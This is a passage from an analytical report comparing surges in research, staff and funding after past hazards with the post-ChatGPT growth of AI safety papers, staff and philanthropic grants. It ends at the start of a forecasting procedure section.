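The table below lists the series in which a salience event plausibly caused the surge. It leaves out asteroid spending, Border Patrol staffing, climate giving and foundation grants for nuclear security, which rose for other reasons or without one clear event.

Peak ratios use the last quiet year as the baseline where there is one. The last three number columns show how much of the peak excess remained three, five and ten years after the peak. Data are "good" if one consistent series covers the years shown, "fair" if the series has gaps, records plans instead of results, or lacks an earlier baseline, and "poor" if it mixes sources or has very few observations.

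| Hazard | Event | Measure | Onset lag | Peak lag | Peak ratio | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil supply | Oct 1973 | US energy research budget | | about 6 years | over 2 | | | | Fair |
| Reactor accidents | Mar 1979 | NRC staff | 6–18 months | about 3 years | 1.2 | | | | Fair |
| West Nile virus | 1999 | Share of papers | | 5 years | | | | | Good |
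| Terrorism | Sept 2001 | Papers | | no clear peak | | | | | Fair |
| Biological attack | Sept 2001 | US biodefense budget | up to 1 year | 4–5 years | 5.8 | 95% | 85% | | Fair |
| Biological attack | Sept 2001 | State preparedness grants | up to 1 year | up to 1 year | | | | 55% (year 11) | Fair |
| Attacks on aircraft | Sept 2001 | Airport screeners | months | 1.5 years | 3.4 | | | | Fair |
| SARS | Feb 2003 | Share of papers, all coronaviruses | under 1 year | 1 year | 11 | | | 22% (year 12) | Good |
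| H1N1 influenza | Apr 2009 | Papers | | 2 years | | | | | Good |
| Offshore drilling | Apr 2010 | Gulf inspectors | up to 14 months | 2–5 years | 1.7 | | | | Fair |
| Ebola | Aug 2014 | Research funding | under 1 year | 5–17 months | 10 | 56% | | | Poor |
| Ebola | Aug 2014 | Papers | under 1 year | 2 years | at least 8 | | | | Poor |
| Ebola | Aug 2014 | Donor aid benefiting many countries | | | 1.2 | | | | Poor |
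| Zika | Feb 2016 | Papers | | 2 years | | | | | Fair |
| COVID-19 | Jan 2020 | New vaccine grants | under 1 year | under 1 year | | 15% | 1% | | Fair |
| Mpox | 2022 | New vaccine grants | | 1 year | | | | | Fair |
| Foreign disasters | Six appeals, 2009–2014 | British donations | days | under 5 weeks | 4.8 | | | | Good |

The retention figures for biodefense use the broad civilian total from fiscal 2006 onwards, excluding BioShield and adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation would also lower the biodefense peak ratio from 5.8 to about 5.1. The state grants and vaccine grants have an assumed baseline of zero.

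The peak ratio for coronavirus papers is 14 by count and 11 by share. Klingelhöfer and colleagues report that the number of articles rose by about 500 percent in 2003, which implies a baseline of about 48 articles in 2002.

### Summarising the table

Peak ratios are best averaged on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 5 to 10. The average of 2 and 10 is then the square root of 2 × 10, or about 4.5, rather than the arithmetic mean of 6.

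Medians are safer than means because one extreme ratio can dominate the mean of a small sample. Taking one budget series per hazard gives ratios of about 2 for oil supply, 5.8 for biological attack and 10 for Ebola, with a mean of 5.9 and a median of 5.8. With Policy Cures' lower estimate of earlier Ebola spending, the Ebola ratio would be 59 and the mean would rise to 22, but the median would still be 5.8.

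Each hazard should count once, however many series it has. Adding donor aid as a fourth budget ratio would lower the median to 3.4, but only because Ebola would then count twice. A reasonable rule is to keep the series that deals most directly with the hazard, which here is Ebola research. Four rows, covering three hazards, date from September 2001. They all reflect the same political reaction, so they are less informative than four unrelated cases would be.

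Papers, budgets and staff need separate summaries because they respond at different speeds and start from different levels. The next table gives medians, with ranges in brackets.

| Measure | Hazards with a peak lag | Peak lag | Hazards with a peak ratio | Peak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 2 years (1–5) | 2 | too few (8–11) |
| Budgets and grants | 5 | about 1 year (under 1–6) | 3 | 5.8 (2–10) |
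| Staff | 3 | 2–3 years (1.5–5) | 3 | 1.7 (1.2–3.4) |

Staff counts have the lowest ratios, but this does not prove that governments hire less readily than they spend. The NRC already had thousands of employees before Three Mile Island, whereas few scientists studied coronaviruses before SARS. Comparing staff and money within one agency is fairer. At the NRC, staff grew faster than the inflation-adjusted budget, but at the offshore regulator, staff grew more slowly than spending.

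A median of three numbers can still change a lot when one is removed. Without Ebola, the median budget ratio falls from 5.8 to 3.4, and without oil supply it rises to 7.6. Three-year retention is even less certain, with a median of 56 percent that falls to about 36 percent without biodefense and rises to about 76 percent without coronavirus vaccines. A forecaster would do better to use the whole retention range, from 15 to 95 percent, than any of these medians.

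### Where effort faded and where it lasted

The table gives some support both to the panic-and-neglect account and to the ratchet account.

British donations, energy research and new grants for coronavirus vaccines lost most or all of their gains. US disaster relief, which is not in the table, did too. According to Baumgartner (2009), in *Taking Advantage of "Crisis"*, it rose by 651 percent to about $83 billion in 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 it fell by 91 percent to about $7 billion, less than in 2004.

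Biodefense, terrorism research, coronavirus research and nuclear regulation all stayed well above their pre-surge levels for years. But whether a surge counts as lasting can depend on when one measures it. The NRC still had about half of its added staff in 2005 and almost none in 2025.

Whether a surge appears to last can also depend on whether later spending is compared with the peak or the starting level. Segal and Baumgartner (2024) report in *How budgets change* that US spending on space flight rose from $0.4 billion in 1955 to $28 billion in 1965, in 2009 dollars, then fell by 66 percent between 1966 and 1975. Spending was still more than 20 times its 1955 level after that fall.

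The table is also a lenient test of the ratchet account, because most rows use a flat baseline, while Higgs's test requires effort to stay above its earlier trend. The choice of baseline can matter, since allowing for the growth of science halves the share of the coronavirus surge that lasted.

A continuing threat is not enough to sustain effort. Grants for coronavirus and mpox vaccines collapsed while both viruses were still spreading, perhaps because the first vaccines had already met the most urgent need. How long the threat lasted could still explain the contrast between research on SARS and on terrorism.

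Effort might also last longer when a law sets up a permanent programme. The NRC and the preparedness grants have lasted for decades, whereas vaccine research depended on new awards each year. But the law protected the preparedness programmes better than it protected their budgets. Spending can also fall without any change in the law if fewer people qualify. Segal and Baumgartner report that US spending on veterans' education, training and rehabilitation fell by 96 percent from 1957 to 1966, as earlier wars receded.

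The effect of a broad definition is easier to isolate, because biodefense has a broad and a strict total for the same years. The strict total fell faster than the broad one, but after six years it was still at 63 percent of its 2006 level, adjusted for inflation, while coronavirus vaccine grants were at 1 percent of theirs after five. The broad definition therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two hazards.

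Biodefense had a permanent programme, a broad definition and a threat that officials believed was continuing. The vaccine grants had only the continuing threat. With so few cases, the table can't show how much a permanent programme contributes on its own. Energy research suggests that such a programme may not be enough, since the United States created a Department of Energy in 1977 and the research budget still fell by more than half in the 1980s.

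### Choosing cases before looking at the effort

Researchers study famous surges because they happened, so a table of them gives little evidence of how often an event leads to a surge. A forecaster needs to know what fraction of the events that made a hazard salient led to a surge, and how large the typical response was across all those events, including those that led to no surge.

Baumgartner's paper shows how much it matters whether one starts with crises and looks for what changed, or starts with the largest budget changes and looks for crises that explain them. He takes the second approach. Of the ten largest yearly increases in total US federal spending between 1791 and 1988, seven came during major wars. One of the other three, in 1844, is an accounting effect, because the government had changed its fiscal year and the 1843 budget covered only six months.

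The connection between wars and large spending increases looks weaker if we start from the wars. Baumgartner lists seven major wars that the United States entered in this period, and two of them, Korea and Vietnam, produced none of the ten largest increases. Defence spending more than tripled during the Korean War, but other spending was by then large enough to reduce the effect on total spending.

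Some large increases did not follow a crisis. Spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, roughly quadrupled in 1967 because the programme had only started paying for care the year before. Baumgartner found it hard to identify a crisis that led to this increase.

To avoid choosing events by outcome, an analyst can start with a list compiled for another purpose, fix the period and minimum severity, and then take every qualifying event or a random sample of them. Each event needs the same measure, the same kind of baseline and the same length of follow-up. Events without a surge stay in the sample with a peak ratio of about 1, and events without data stay on the list, marked as unknown.

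WHO's emergency declarations provide a convenient list of infectious disease hazards. Zhang and colleagues name six between 2009 and early 2020: H1N1, polio, Ebola in West Africa, Zika, Ebola in the DRC and COVID-19. They left out polio because scientists had already studied it for over a century. The number of papers surged after four of the other five declarations, but did not visibly increase after the one for Ebola in the DRC.

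The surge rate is therefore four out of five without polio, and four or five out of six with it. Leaving out polio makes sense for comparing the shape of surges, but it would bias an estimate of their frequency, because one might expect a small response to an emergency about an old, heavily studied disease. The rate also applies only to outbreaks serious enough for WHO to declare an emergency.

At least three events in the earlier sections attracted wide attention but little measured effort:

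- The Ebola outbreak in the DRC from 2018 to 2020 was the second deadliest on record. Zhang and colleagues' series shows no surge in papers, although research funding did rebound.
- After WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, new vaccine grants kept falling, according to Fleming and colleagues.
- After the Chelyabinsk meteor of 2013, the next asteroid budget that officials prepared was no larger, by Dreier's figures.

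Including such cases can greatly change a summary. The three budget ratios of 2, 5.8 and 10 have a median of 5.8, but adding mpox in 2024 and Chelyabinsk, each with a ratio of 1, lowers it to 2. These two cases are not a random sample either, so 2 is no better an estimate than 5.8. Still, the size of the drop suggests the choice of cases matters more than the choice of baseline, at least for the median.

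### How often budgets jump anyway

Political scientists have studied budget changes without selecting particular events. They calculate the yearly percentage change in every spending category and pool the results. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues did this for several countries in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*. They found many tiny changes, few moderate ones and a surprising number of very large ones, and concluded that the pattern is general. They published their data and code, which an analyst can use to count jumps of any size.

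The pattern is similar under very different governments. *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending* (Breunig, Koski and Mortensen, 2009) compared 3,286 yearly spending changes in the United States with 832 in Denmark. In both countries, small changes were three times as common as they would be under a normal distribution (a bell curve), and increases of 50 percent or more were also more common.

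*Incrementalism in Appropriations*, by Anderson and Harbridge, reports how often spending changes by different amounts, which a forecaster needs to know. It covers US domestic spending that Congress decides each year, from 1955 to 2002, including emergency laws and adjusted for inflation. The table shows the percentage of yearly changes of each size, counting increases and cuts together. The broad categories are programme areas such as pollution control, and the single items are the smallest budget lines available.

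| Size of yearly change | Broad categories | Single items |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 48.4 | 47.2 |
| 10–50% | 37.5 | 29.2 |
| 50–100% | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| Over 100% | 6.7 | 9.8 |

In a typical year, then, about one in 15 broad categories and one in 10 single items at least doubled or fell to zero. The 37 percent increase in offshore safety spending after Deepwater Horizon was fairly ordinary, since 31 percent of changes in single items were larger than 30 percent. The first jump in biodefense spending, 280 percent between fiscal 2001 and 2002, was much more unusual, but the 20 largest increases that Baumgartner lists for categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2008 all exceeded 500 percent.

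Large budget jumps are common enough that one could follow an event by coincidence. If each year's change were independent, the chance of at least one change of over 100 percent in any five years would be 29 percent for a broad budget category and 40 percent for a single item. The true figures are probably lower, because big changes cluster in a few erratic budgets. In Baumgartner's list for the 17 main areas of government, community development and energy account for 12 of the 20 largest increases.

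A benchmark from similar programmes is therefore best. Breunig and colleagues found that health budgets had few extreme changes in either country, while agriculture and defence had many. So a doubling of health spending after an outbreak is stronger evidence of a response than a doubling of farm subsidies after a drought.

Very large jumps in the whole federal budget are rarer. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, found increases of more than 150 percent in only 5 of 197 years, and no war since 1947 changed total spending as much as the largest earlier wars did.

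Surges that build slowly may also not stand out in yearly changes. Segal and Baumgartner grouped 3,699 changes in US spending into runs in the same direction, ignoring one-year reversals that were undone the next year. Almost 65 percent of the changes belonged to runs of at least four years. The median total increase in growing runs of that length was 112 percent. A peak ratio of about 2, as in energy research, is therefore normal for a budget that keeps growing for several years, but ratios of 5.8 or 10 are not.

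Some decline after a peak is normal too. Cambridge University Press' *Do governments maintain major policy changes?* summarises research by Carla Flink and Scott Robinson on teaching budgets in Texas school districts from 1993 to 2010, which did not involve a hazard. Unusually large increases tended to be followed by cuts the next year, and large cuts by increases, but the reversals were only partial. Because a peak is the highest point in a series, effort falls after it even if nobody has lost interest, so retention of 80 or 90 percent after one year is weak evidence of neglect.

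The benchmark is less useful for extreme surges. Jones and colleagues' law implies that large changes follow a power law, which would let analysts estimate the chance of jumps larger than any observed. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested this on 204 yearly changes in total government spending. Only 60 were large enough to use in comparing curves, and although a power law was consistent with the data, others, including the log-normal, fitted about equally well. Curves that give similar frequencies for budget doublings can give very different ones for tenfold growth, so the observed frequencies are a reasonable guide to doublings but not to a surge as large as the one in Ebola research.

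## The growth of AI safety effort measured the same way

AI safety is work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by pursuing goals their developers did not intend or helping someone make a biological weapon. The number of AI safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025. Staff and donations also grew quickly. Papers, staff and donations were all still rising at the last count, so it is too early to measure how long the surge will last.

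### Choosing the event date

No single disaster made AI risk salient the way Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so an analyst has to choose among several possible starting dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to large language models, on November 30, 2022. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On May 30, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking.

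The choice of starting event can determine whether a lag is positive or negative. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. This was five months after ChatGPT's release but a month before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. This was seven months after ChatGPT's release and about five weeks after the statement.

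ChatGPT's release is the best main date because attention was already widespread by the time of the later events. Some people who signed the statement already worked on AI safety, so the statement was partly a product of the effort that the analyst is trying to explain. The Mythos release is more useful as a second event that might have added to a surge already under way.

### Conference papers

The paper counts come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

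| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

In 2025, the AI safety count was 15.5 times its 2022 level, and the share was 6.3 times its 2022 level. The 2026 data are incomplete, but the share so far is 8.7 times the 2022 level. It is fairly comparable with earlier years because safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

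The field was already growing before ChatGPT. A straight line through the counts for 2019 to 2022 predicts 83 papers in 2025, while constant percentage growth predicts about 250. The actual 2025 count is 8.9 times the first prediction and 3.0 times the second. Four years of small counts are not enough to tell which trend is right.

The onset year also depends on which trend is assumed. A straight line gives 59 papers for 2023, and a constant growth rate gives 89. The actual count was 101, which is clearly above the straight line but within the ordinary scatter around the constant-rate trend. The 2024 count was far above both, so the onset is 2023 with the straight line and 2024 with the constant growth rate.

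Submission deadlines make 2024 a more plausible year than 2023 for a response to ChatGPT. The ICLR deadline is in about late September for a conference the following spring, the ICML deadline in about late January for July, and the NeurIPS deadline in about mid-May for December. The 2023 ICLR papers were therefore complete before ChatGPT existed, and researchers had less than six months to respond to it before the 2023 NeurIPS deadline. The 2024 papers, submitted between September 2023 and May 2024, are the first full set that could be a response.

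| Event | First conference with a later deadline | Time from event to submission of 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | ICML 2023 | 10–18 months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | ICLR 2024 | 4–12 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | – |

None of the 2026 papers in the classification can be a response to the Mythos release, because their authors had submitted them by about the end of January. NeurIPS authors had only about a month between the release and their deadline, so the 2027 ICLR papers will be the first good test.

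A second count shows similar growth. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4 percent of that year's papers. The two counts are not independent, because both used models from DeepSeek and the three conferences in the first count supplied about 61 percent of the 2025 papers in the second.

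Silva and Oduro's checks give some idea of how reliable such classifiers are. A first pass, which deliberately kept doubtful cases, found 3,172 safety papers, and a more detailed second pass confirmed 2,182 of them. A model from another developer made the same decision 98 percent of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all, but only 85 percent of the time on whether that concern was central. The first-pass and confirmed counts rose in parallel, so loose screening affects the number of papers counted more than the growth in that number.

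### How the definition changes the count

Both counts use a narrow definition of safety, centred on very capable AI systems. Silva and Oduro compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose definition also included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro's safety class contained only 27 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research.

A broader definition of AI safety can make most of the surge disappear. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences for keywords and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. But safety's share of all papers there rose only from 9 to 12 percent, a ratio of 1.3. Their search covered topics such as hate speech and factual errors, which many researchers were already studying before ChatGPT.

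The broadest count includes journals and conferences in every field. Figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 English-language articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024, nearly 100 times the three-conference count for those years. Over the period, the number of articles with American authors grew by 66 percent and the number with Chinese authors by 365 percent, while the three-conference count grew 41-fold.

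The narrow definition better measures the response to the hazard described in the extinction statement, but much of the research is only loosely connected to catastrophe. In Silva and Oduro's data, 72 percent of safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling models that might be working against their users.

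The three-conference classification also leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so it is a poor guide to some of this work. It includes only nine papers on control in eight years, although several organisations work mainly on that subject.

Most of the additional conference papers came from outside the dedicated safety field. The compilers searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of papers without a link grew from 4 to 804.

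Some of the outsiders are probably newcomers to the subject, like the many first-time authors who wrote about SARS, and their work is added effort. Others may have done similar research before and relabelled it as safety once the subject became popular. One could estimate the split by checking what the researchers who wrote the 2026 papers were publishing in 2021.

Relabelling can also hide effort. One technique for making models behave as intended is to train them on people's ratings of their answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field based on 323 dated events, reports that papers on this technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became standard practice in AI development. Counting these papers as safety research produces a huge surge, while counting them as ordinary engineering leaves out work that began as safety research.

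The names of institutions also change. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An analyst who searched later budgets for "AI safety institute" would miss both.

### Staff

The most detailed estimate is that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, a factor of 2.8, or about 40 percent a year. Technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600, while staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500.

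In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, the same researcher had projected 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The later list contains 620, only 1.3 times the projection, which is a rare example of a baseline recorded before the event. Part of the difference may come from better counting, because the later list includes organisations that the first had missed.

About 240 of the 620 technical FTEs were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. That is three quarters of the increase since 2022, so the growth came mainly from new organisations. Three new government bodies account for about a fifth of the growth in all staff, with 75 FTEs listed at the British institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American institute.

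These numbers are partly guesswork. The researcher found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Readers of the estimate found several errors:

- A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the list gives 10 FTEs, put the true number at about 18.
- Another reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 technical safety staff, not 30.
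- Only about a quarter of the 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may work on risks from very advanced AI.
- Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.
- Several Chinese research groups are missing.

A more basic objection is that the list counts staff at organisations known for AI safety, so it omits a university researcher who spends half her time on safety but may include an accountant at a safety charity. One reader noticed that each new version had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the technical count might be 50 to 100 percent too low for the same reason.

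The historical series is less reliable than the separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 because it assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. The series therefore overstates past staff numbers and understates growth. Its fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21 percent a year, compared with about 26 percent from the two separate estimates.

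The count ends in September 2025, before a wave of hiring. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months of 2026 and planned to have about 50 within another year. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, was roughly tripling its capacity. Two organisations are too few to update a field-wide total, and these two are probably among the fastest-growing.

### Philanthropic commitments and payments

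Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

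Grants from other donors are growing too. The table uses figures, in millions of dollars, from the funding platform Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Expected commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target, since removed from its website |
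| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private information |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The 2026 total is 3.3 times the 2025 total, but much of it is money that funders had only said they would give. Some money may also be counted twice, such as when one fund gives through another. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund added together two Coefficient Giving funds, whose combined scope differs from that of the account.

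Removing the largest funder, as with nuclear security grants, still leaves an increase. Without Coefficient Giving, the total rises from $157 million to $852 million. But the donors overlap more than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grants and contributing to Lightcone Commons.

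As with vaccine grants, many of these commitments cover several years of payments. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If it paid half of each year's commitments immediately and half the following year, its payments would be about $260 million in 2025, $675 million in 2026 and, even if it committed nothing new in 2027, $500 million that year. Measured by commitments, effort would fall to zero in 2027, but grantees would still receive about three quarters as much as in 2026.

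The OpenAI Foundation had a larger gap between promises and payments. By late September 2026, it had announced $815 million across all its programmes and approved agreements for more than $750 million, but had paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million for "AI resilience", a category that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

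Intended spending is larger still. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. It argues that too few people are available to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving had 43 staff on its AI grant teams in late 2026, so committing $1 billion would mean about $23 million per person. The money philanthropists hope to spend should count as effort only once someone has committed it.

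Another error would be to add recipients' announcements to funders' totals, which would count some grants twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made in 2025 to the research organisation FAR.AI by funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which appear in Manifund's figures. Manifund's database, *Trace*, covers more than 800 funders, but it uses AI to assign most grants to causes and includes guesses for funders that do not report their giving. The total it tracked rose from $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion within months of its launch, partly because its compilers kept adding older grants.

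### When the money began to rise

Some funding was already growing fast before ChatGPT. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts grants for AI governance at $1.5 million in 2020 and $3.6 million in 2021. They nearly tripled to $10.3 million in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. In 2023 they grew more slowly, by about 79 percent, to $18.4 million.

The baseline year is also unusual. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety. FTX collapsed that November, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out in the same month. Yearly totals therefore cannot separate the effect of the lost donations from the effect of ChatGPT's release as a salience event.

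Coefficient Giving attributes its later expansion to faster progress in AI, the growing use of AI to write code, AI companies' rapid revenue growth and an expected wave of new donations. It had already more than doubled its commitments in 2025, so the Mythos release cannot have started the increase, though it might still have affected how much Coefficient Giving gave later in 2026.

New donors have been slower to arrive. In July, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Some newer money followed, including €50 million over three to seven years that the German investor Jan Beckers committed in September. Until then, salience seems to have increased funding mainly by leading existing donors to give more.

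### Public and company money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $128 million in grants from 2014 to 2019 (about $21 million a year), $242 million in 2022 and 2023 (about $121 million a year), and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026 (about $134 million a year). The public funding it lists includes $159 million for the British institute, $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from the US National Science Foundation and Australia.

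The history concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is doubtful, because Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, well over the $335 million that the history lists from all sources over a longer period. If the omitted grants were included, philanthropy could easily still be the larger source.

Some funds mix public and private money. The British institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, but has not published how much each gave, so an analyst can count the whole fund once but cannot divide it among governments, companies and foundations.

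Companies' grants to outside researchers are small by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports grants of more than $5 million to 11 projects from a fund that leading AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023 with just over $10 million. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. That averages $50 million a year, but the donation is in kind and the valuation is Nvidia's own. Safety start-ups have also raised about $268 million in venture capital. This money pays for some of the same research as grants, but investors expect a profit, so it is best shown separately.

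### Comparison with earlier surges

The next table compares the AI figures with those for earlier hazards. The AI ratios are for the latest full year, which is probably not the peak.

| Measure | Baseline | 2025 | Ratio so far | Earlier peak ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 48 (2022) | 744 | 15.5 | 14 for coronaviruses, at least 8 for Ebola |
| Share of papers | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% | 6.3 | 11 for coronaviruses |
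| Staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 | 2.8 | 1.2–3.4 |
| Largest funder's commitments | $168m (2024) | $351m | 2.1 | 2–10 for public budgets |

The funding ratio leaves out the first two years after ChatGPT, much as a 2014 baseline leaves out the start of the Ebola response. Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding was $81.7 million in 2021. With that as the baseline, the ratio would be 4.3 for 2025 and about 12 for the amount expected in 2026. However, the 2021 total is defined differently from the later ones and includes some large multi-year grants.

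The AI surge is similar in size to earlier ones, but its timing is different. Papers on SARS, H1N1, Ebola and Zika peaked within two years, while the share of AI safety papers was still growing in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The closest parallels are terrorism research, which had no clear peak, and energy research, which peaked after about six years. In both cases new events kept renewing attention, as new AI models have done since 2022.

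### Growth in AI research and the use of AI researchers

The hazard also seems to be growing, which is unusual. After Three Mile Island, the number of American reactors rose slowly, so extra regulators meant more staff per reactor. AI research has expanded much faster. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, about 26 percent a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so these figures slightly exaggerate the growth.

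Whether safety research has kept up with generative AI research again depends on how safety research is defined. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about ten times as many papers on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, in 2025 as in 2022. For every 100 of these papers, their search found about 67 safety papers in 2022 and 22 in 2025. But by the narrow definition, safety papers grew more than 15-fold, faster than generative AI papers. Both the absolute amount of safety effort and its ratio to AI research are therefore worth reporting, since the amount can rise while the ratio falls.

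AI systems now do part of the safety research. Suppose a team of 20 people uses AI to do work that would once have needed 40. The staff count would stay the same, while the number of papers might double. Spending would rise by the cost of the computing power, which could be more or less than 20 salaries. If AI also doubles the speed at which more powerful models are developed, the team's output will not have grown relative to the pace of that development.

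This affects each measure differently. FTEs increasingly understate the work done, and a given number of papers represents less human effort. Spending still measures the resources used, but not what they buy. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for talent. Paying the same researcher more raises spending without adding a person. The best check is probably to record staff, computing power and salaries separately for a fixed group of organisations.

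### Safety work inside AI companies

The largest gap in all these series is data on the companies that build the most powerful models. They employ many safety researchers but do not regularly publish how many, or what they spend on them. The 2025 staff list gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, which some readers found surprisingly low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people.

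The companies' papers are a weak substitute. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, about 31 a year. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position. If so, the number of published papers could fall even while the work continued.

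Company promises are also hard to use as a measure of effort. When OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of its computing power over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both of the team's leaders had left. A data series that counted the promise in 2023 would include one of the largest commitments in the field's history, though the team can't have received most of it.

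A similar problem will arise with the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of the year. Some already have such teams, and could meet the requirement by renaming them or moving staff from other safety work. To tell how much the accord adds, an analyst would need to compare each company's number of safety staff before and after the announcement, using the same definition for both counts.

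## Forecasting future AI safety effort from past surges

A foundation that wants to forecast how many people will be working on AI safety three years after a major AI incident can start from past surges, but they are weak evidence. Only three have staff counts, and all three involved government employees, whereas most AI safety staff work for charities, universities and companies. The forecast will therefore need wide ranges and some openly stated guesses.

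### The procedure

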